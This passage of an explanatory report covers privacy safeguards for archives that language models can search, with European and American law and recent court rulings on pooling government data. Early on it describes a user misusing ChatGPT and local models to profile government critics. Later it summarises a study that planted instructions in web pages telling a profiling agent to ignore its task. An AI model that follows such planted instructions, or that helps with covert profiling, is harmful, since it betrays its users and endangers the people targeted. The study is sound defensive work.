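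OpenAI learned more about the operation because the user came back after the refusal. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit a series of such reports, which described 300 operators in one province, more than a hundred tactics against critics of the government, and Chinese open-weight models running locally for tasks that included profiling the targets. Investigators could check some of these claims against public evidence. They found the campaign's hashtag on several websites, and a 2023 news report matched the user's account of a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian. If OpenAI had closed the account in mid-October, it would not have seen the report on the Takaichi campaign. A developer that finds an abuser therefore has to choose between ending its own part in the work at once and learning about the rest of it.

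A log could be useful for ordinary archives too. It would show a data protection officer when the council began sending its letters to a model, which fields it asked for and how many letters it sent. If those fields included drinking and police visits, the council could hardly claim afterwards that it had only been sorting its post. This only works if the developer keeps the log and someone with the power to act can see it. Anthropic says it shares what it learns with authorities where appropriate, but that may not help in a case like the one in Mali, where the consultant was working for the authorities.

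## What the holder of an archive can do

The council's data protection officer can find out what the council is doing with its letters by asking the clerks and opening the page on Joan Pickard, without a developer's log. A developer sees one email and a list of fields, but the archive holder knows who wrote the email and why, what else the software attached to it, and who will read the result. The holder also decides what to keep and who may search it. It has only its own work to judge, while a developer has to pick out a few abusers among perhaps a million customers.

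This advantage protects people only if the holder wants to protect them. A council has good reason to stop a clerk who looks up a neighbour. But a head of housing who orders a page on every tenant can also switch off whatever would prevent it. The controls then depend on somebody the head of housing can't overrule, such as a court, a regulator or an outside auditor. A holder can also be forced to disclose its records. In November 2026 a judge ruled that New York City must answer a federal subpoena seeking details of the people living in a Bronx homeless shelter, according to Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026).

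### Keeping less, and keeping it apart

Deleting a letter protects the people in it from a nosy clerk, a thief, a later government and a subpoena. If the council deleted correspondence after five years, nothing would be left on Pickard's page. But her lawyer would also lose the letter in which she asked the council not to give anyone her new phone number, which would be her best evidence if the council gave it out. Separate time limits for each kind of record reduce that loss. Nobody needs the recording of a call about bins once the crew knows where to collect them, but the records of a tenancy dispute may be needed for years.

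Deletion has to include the extracted records. If the council erases the 2012 call but keeps the row that reads "chemotherapy", it still holds the sensitive fact but can no longer check it against the original.

Pickard told the refuse team about her chemotherapy and the housing office about her husband. If each office has its own archive, software and list of permitted users, no page contains both facts. EFF argues that government records become dangerous when agencies pool them and use them for purposes unrelated to the original one. Separating the archives doesn't help if a long letter tells the housing office everything, or once one person can search both archives.

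### A reason for each name

When files on people are easy to open, some staff misuse them, as has happened with police databases. In 2016 the Associated Press asked American police forces about officers who had misused confidential databases. It counted more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which officers resigned or were fired or suspended, and more than 250 with lighter penalties. Some officers had looked up romantic partners, neighbours or journalists. The count is a minimum, because it covers only the misuse that forces noticed and disclosed.

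A holder can make staff type a reason before they open a page on someone, but a typed reason is easy to fake. Press reports from 2024 describe a police chief in Kansas who used number-plate cameras 228 times to follow a former girlfriend and her new partner, and entered false reasons. In Texas in 2025, a sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 cameras with the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her safety. Having to type a reason didn't stop the chief or the sheriff's office, but the Texas entry let reporters find and question that search afterwards.

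Software can check the clerk's reason for a search against something the clerk can't invent, such as an open case in that tenant's name. A second person can approve the exceptions, where no such record exists. The FBI tightened its rules for searching Section 702 data in 2021 and 2022. Staff had to choose to include that data in a search, and a lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more terms. By the government's count, searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022. One cyberattack investigation accounted for well over a million of the 2021 searches, but the fall was large even without it.

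A warrant is stricter, because a judge reads the reason before the search. That suits detectives who want a suspect's messages, but not a clerk who takes Pickard's call about a leaking tap. The clerk could see Pickard's current tenancy and recent letters without giving a reason, and would need one only to open the full page.

### Questions about everyone

If a clerk asks which tenants have a husband who drinks, a rule about name searches doesn't apply, because the clerk hasn't named anyone. The answer lists people the clerk had no reason to suspect. A holder can block questions that return such a list and still allow counts, such as how many tenants asked to pay their rent late in 2008. Very small counts need blocking too, because "one tenant in Mill Lane" may be enough to identify Pickard.

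Some useful searches have to return a list of people. A benefits office looking for unanswered pleas for help doesn't know beforehand who wrote them. It could approve the wording of that one search in advance, publish it, and let staff run it only as written. A clerk could still search for people one name at a time, so the holder also needs a daily limit on name searches.

The federal database SAVE shows what can happen when a holder removes this kind of limit. Government agencies use SAVE to check people's immigration status, for example when someone applies for benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security added records of citizens born in the United States, connected the system to Social Security records and allowed bulk searches, according to *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). States could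 then upload entire voter lists. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that tens of millions of voter records went through the system, which wrongly flagged some eligible voters.

### Letting people see and correct their files

The links between facts and sources help Pickard only if she can see the page. She would know at once that she didn't write the letter about parking permits. Once she says so, the council should record that the letter is not hers, or the software may attach it again the next time it runs. The council should also tell everyone who has received a copy of the page about the mistake.

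Showing people their files is also risky. Pickard's husband knows her date of birth and old address, and could pose as her to get her new phone number. The page also includes a worried letter from her daughter and a complaint from R. Osei, neither of whom wrote for her to read. The council would have to check identities carefully and remove other people's details, which takes staff time.

A right to correct a record does little if the holder acts on the record before it is corrected. According to the district court, some members of the organisations that challenged SAVE lost their voter registration after the system wrongly identified them as noncitizens. Another member, in Louisiana, showed that Social Security records did not reflect her naturalisation. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) that she would probably have had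 to supply more proof of citizenship, even though the error was in the government's record.

### Logs that an outsider reads

A useful log shows who searched, for whom and why, and which records the software displayed. EU law already requires something similar of police forces, whose logs must make it possible to establish when and why somebody consulted a record and, as far as possible, who did.

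Someone has to read the log, and a random sample can easily miss rare abuse. Suppose staff make 10,000 searches a year, 20 of them improper. An auditor who reads 500 searches at random has more than a one-in-three chance of missing all 20. A better audit starts with searches that have no open case behind them, searches for colleagues or relatives, and repeated searches for the same person. The last of these checks alone would have flagged the Kansas chief's 228 searches.

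The auditor should come from outside, because an internal auditor may report to whoever ordered the dossiers. An audit still finds misuse only after it has happened. The log also needs protection, since it shows whom the council has looked up in connection with domestic violence. It does not record searches run on a copy of the archive.

### Limits on copying

Lermen and colleagues recommend that online platforms limit how fast anyone can collect user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. They call restricting access the most effective short-term protection. At the council, a limit of 200 letters a day per clerk would hardly affect ordinary work, but copying all 600,000 would take one clerk more than eight years. The limit would not stop an administrator who can lift it, or a thief who has that administrator's password.

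The federal government's handling of Medicaid records shows how quickly a holder can lose track of copies. A court had allowed health officials to give ICE a few details about immigrants without lawful status, but NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that in January 2026 they sent much more, including a file on millions of people, some of them in the country legally. ICE shared that data with Palantir, the company behind the ELITE app. Officials were supposed to have deleted the file, but in July the government admitted that the health agency had sent it to ICE again by mistake.

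ICE deleted the second copy. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the January file. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to say whether the agency had found every version. Palantir says it purged the data, and the evidence officials gave the states included a redacted chat in which ICE staff apparently asked it to delete the file.

The official said that ICE had not used the re-sent file for law enforcement. Even if it led to no arrests, the health agency could no longer require a reason for each search, log the searches or correct a wrong address in the copies.

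### Rewriting text before release

A holder that wants to share an archive can remove identifying details first. Deleting names is the simplest method, but Walia and colleagues' tool missed at least one name in 2.1% of police narratives. At that rate, 12,600 of the council's 600,000 letters and emails would still contain a name. Other details can also identify people. An agent apparently named nine of the 125 scientists in the partly redacted interviews.

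Language models can also look for those other details. In *Large Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues had a model guess personal facts about a writer and identify the clues it had used. The model then rewrote the text to weaken those clues, and the process repeated. In tests on real and invented online posts, this method protected writers better than commercial anonymising tools and kept more of the meaning. Most of the 50 people in a study preferred the rewritten texts.

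The rewriting still removes useful detail. A letter that says "my mother at 14 Mill Lane has twice left the gas on since Easter" might become "a relative is worried about an older tenant's memory". A researcher could still count families worried about dementia, but could not study which signs they notice first. The protection may also weaken, because the test measured only what models of that period could guess, and later models can be used on the same published letters. Rewriting also does not limit what the council can do, since it still has the originals.

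*Profiling for Pennies* tested what people can do about pages already online. Four models tried to profile people whose pages contained a planted instruction to ignore the task, planted false facts or both. Of the twelve combinations of model and defence, ten never worked, and the other two worked 0.23% of the time. Even 0.23% may be too high, because unreadable output counted as a success for the defence, as it did in the paper's test of an instruction to refuse.

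The paper also suggests measures for publishers but did not test them. Publishers could remove hidden data from files, stop linking people's profiles across sites, and use initials where readers don't need a full name. Hidden data in 15 of the 49 PDFs that the agent collected revealed who or what had produced them, and seven of 49 images still contained details such as the camera model, in some cases with a location. Initials would hide the writer of a published planning objection from a simple name search, but would do little to conceal her identity if the objection mentioned her street and her illness.

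Asking publishers to delete pages worked better, at least for a few people. The researchers helped volunteers send erasure requests citing the agent's findings, and publishers removed the pages and copies elsewhere. But people can only request the removal of pages they know about, and most people will never see a report like the volunteers'.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most companies and public bodies, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR regulates what a holder does with personal data it obtained lawfully, which American search law mostly doesn't.

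| Duty | What the holder must do | What it means for Pickard's page |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | Use data only in ways compatible with the reason for collecting it | She phoned about her bins, and a general file on her is a different purpose |
| Storage limit | Keep data no longer than the purpose needs | The council would struggle to justify a 2012 call |
| Sensitive data | Meet an extra condition for health, religion, politics and similar subjects | The chemotherapy needs its own legal ground |
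| Impact assessment | Assess the risks before starting high-risk work | The council must do this before a model reads the first letter |
| Information and access | Tell people about new uses and give them their data on request, normally within a month | She can ask for the page, including the letter that isn't hers |
| Automated decisions | Avoid leaving significant decisions to software alone, with some exceptions | Software alone shouldn't end her tenancy |

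A human signature may not be enough to satisfy the last rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Schufa, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders, makes an automated decision when it produces a score if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a council could not avoid the rule by having a caseworker approve whatever the page implied. But the page contains facts rather than a score, so a court might rule differently. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025, though less for decisions that use sensitive data.

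The GDPR makes exceptions for archiving in the public interest and for historical research, which it treats as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, subject to safeguards. This helps the historian with the secret police files. The GDPR does not cover national security, and police forces follow separate rules. The holder also makes the first judgement about its own purpose and risks. If it gets that wrong and tells nobody, Pickard won't know there is anything to complain about.

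Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned predicting solely from a profile that a person will commit a crime, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the emotion ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or face. An employer that analysed the tone of recorded calls could therefore break the law, while one that searched written chats for unhappy staff would not break this ban. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on inferring emotions, as written, are not limited to biometric data.

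The Act treats other uses as high-risk, including software that evaluates eligibility for public benefits, helps manage workers or supports certain police work. A public body that uses such a system must assess its effect on people's rights, have trained staff oversee it, notify the people it affects and keep its logs for at least six months. Software for a narrow clerical task can fall outside the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people. An agency might argue that a page that only collects facts doesn't evaluate anyone and so isn't profiling.

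The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the uses above. A holder therefore has to check which date applies before relying on them.

### What American law requires

The nearest American equivalent for government files is the Privacy Act of 1974. In the 1960s officials proposed a computerised centre that would combine different agencies' data on individuals, probably matching records by Social Security number. The public objected, and Congress passed the Act to prevent, in words the district court quotes, "anything resembling a '1984' personal dossier on a citizen".

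The US Privacy Act of 1974 requires a federal agency to announce each system of records and say what it contains and how people can see and contest their entries. The agency must also give the public 30 days to comment on a new use. Agencies must keep records accurate enough to be fair to the people they describe. They may share records without consent only in limited circumstances, such as for a purpose compatible with the one for which the records were collected. A 1988 amendment requires written agreements before agencies match certain records by computer.

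These rules have large gaps. They cover federal agencies, but not city councils or employers. They protect citizens and permanent residents but not other immigrants. An agency can disclose records for law enforcement, and criminal investigators can exempt their own systems from many of the rules on access and correction.

The definition of a system of records also fits language models poorly. It covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier, such as a number, so it excludes a box of letters that nobody has indexed. It might also exclude Pickard's letters if a model found them by searching for illness and late rent, although a search for her name would retrieve the same letters. If the agency then stored the results under her name, the definition would cover them.

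*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limits what the government can demand from a holder. Investigators had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records, almost 13,000 points, without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled for Carpenter five to four, so a phone company can now insist on a warrant for such records. The majority called its decision narrow and left in place older cases that let the government obtain bank records and lists of dialled numbers without a warrant. Neither this ruling nor *Chatrie* restricts what a company does with its own records, or clearly prevents an agency from buying them.

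Data brokers have fewer duties, and most of those come from the states. California's Delete Act, which created the single deletion request, also requires brokers to check for new requests at least every 45 days. A broker can be fined $200 a day for each request it ignores. But the Act applies to companies that sell data on people they have no direct relationship with, so it doesn't cover an employer's chats. It also exempts much of the data brokers take from public records, which supply a large part of a people-search profile.

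### Rulings on pooled federal data

In 2025 and 2026, American courts considered how far these limits apply when agencies pool their files. The Medicaid case concerns a 2025 agreement between the health agency and ICE that would let ICE receive personal data on nearly 80 million patients. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) quotes a warning from KFF, a health policy group, that if the agency's data resembled what researchers receive, nobody could use it to identify which immigrants lacked lawful status.

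In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the sharing of Medicaid data with ICE for the states that had sued. In *CA v. HHS* (2025), he found no sign that the agencies had weighed the disruption to Medicaid or considered giving ICE only addresses of people in the country illegally. The agencies then wrote an explanation, and in December he allowed part of the plan because an immigration statute says that any agency's information on the identity and location of noncitizens "shall be made available" to Homeland Security on request. For people who are not lawfully resident, *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025) lets the agencies share only six fields: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. They may not share these fields for anyone else.

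The states had argued that patients relied on the old promise not to use their data for immigration enforcement. The government replied that reliance by people without lawful status deserved little or no weight, and the judge accepted this under a standard that gives agencies wide discretion. If a limit on how data may be used exists only as agency policy, the agency can therefore remove it by writing a better justification for the change.

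After learning of the January transfers, Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. On 3 September he ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He left the two sides to agree on protection for others in the country lawfully but temporarily. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* says he was unsure how his order should apply to people who were brought to the country as children and have permission to stay.

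The SAVE case tested the Privacy Act more directly. Homeland Security launched the expanded database in May 2025 without first publishing the required notice. In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the database, holding that it violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act and that the agencies had known the citizenship data was unreliable. On 25 September the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the government use the database while the case continues, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026).

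The majority relied on a 1996 immigration law under which no agency or official may restrict others from sending Homeland Security information about a person's citizenship or immigration status, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The justices reasoned that officials could not obey both this law and the privacy statutes, so the 1996 law probably prevails. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that when a statute forbids disclosure, the restriction comes from the statute and not from an official, so the 1996 law does not override it. The majority called that distinction "illusory" because somebody has to enforce the statute. The majority was only predicting how the case will end, but while the order stands, the Privacy Act does little to stop agencies from pooling citizenship data.

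Other courts have reached different results. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a New York judge declined to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' information with other agencies, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm. A judge in Washington struck down the Justice Department's policy of collecting unredacted voter data to check against immigration databases, reasoning that Congress wrote the voting laws to protect the right to vote, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*.

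The two immigration statutes that weakened the privacy rules in these cases cover identity, location, citizenship and immigration status, not diagnoses or family disputes. Chhabria's December order relies on that limit and bars the health agency from sharing the six permitted fields if it can't separate them from health records or from data on citizens. A holder that stores such fields separately can therefore answer a lawful demand without handing over other records.
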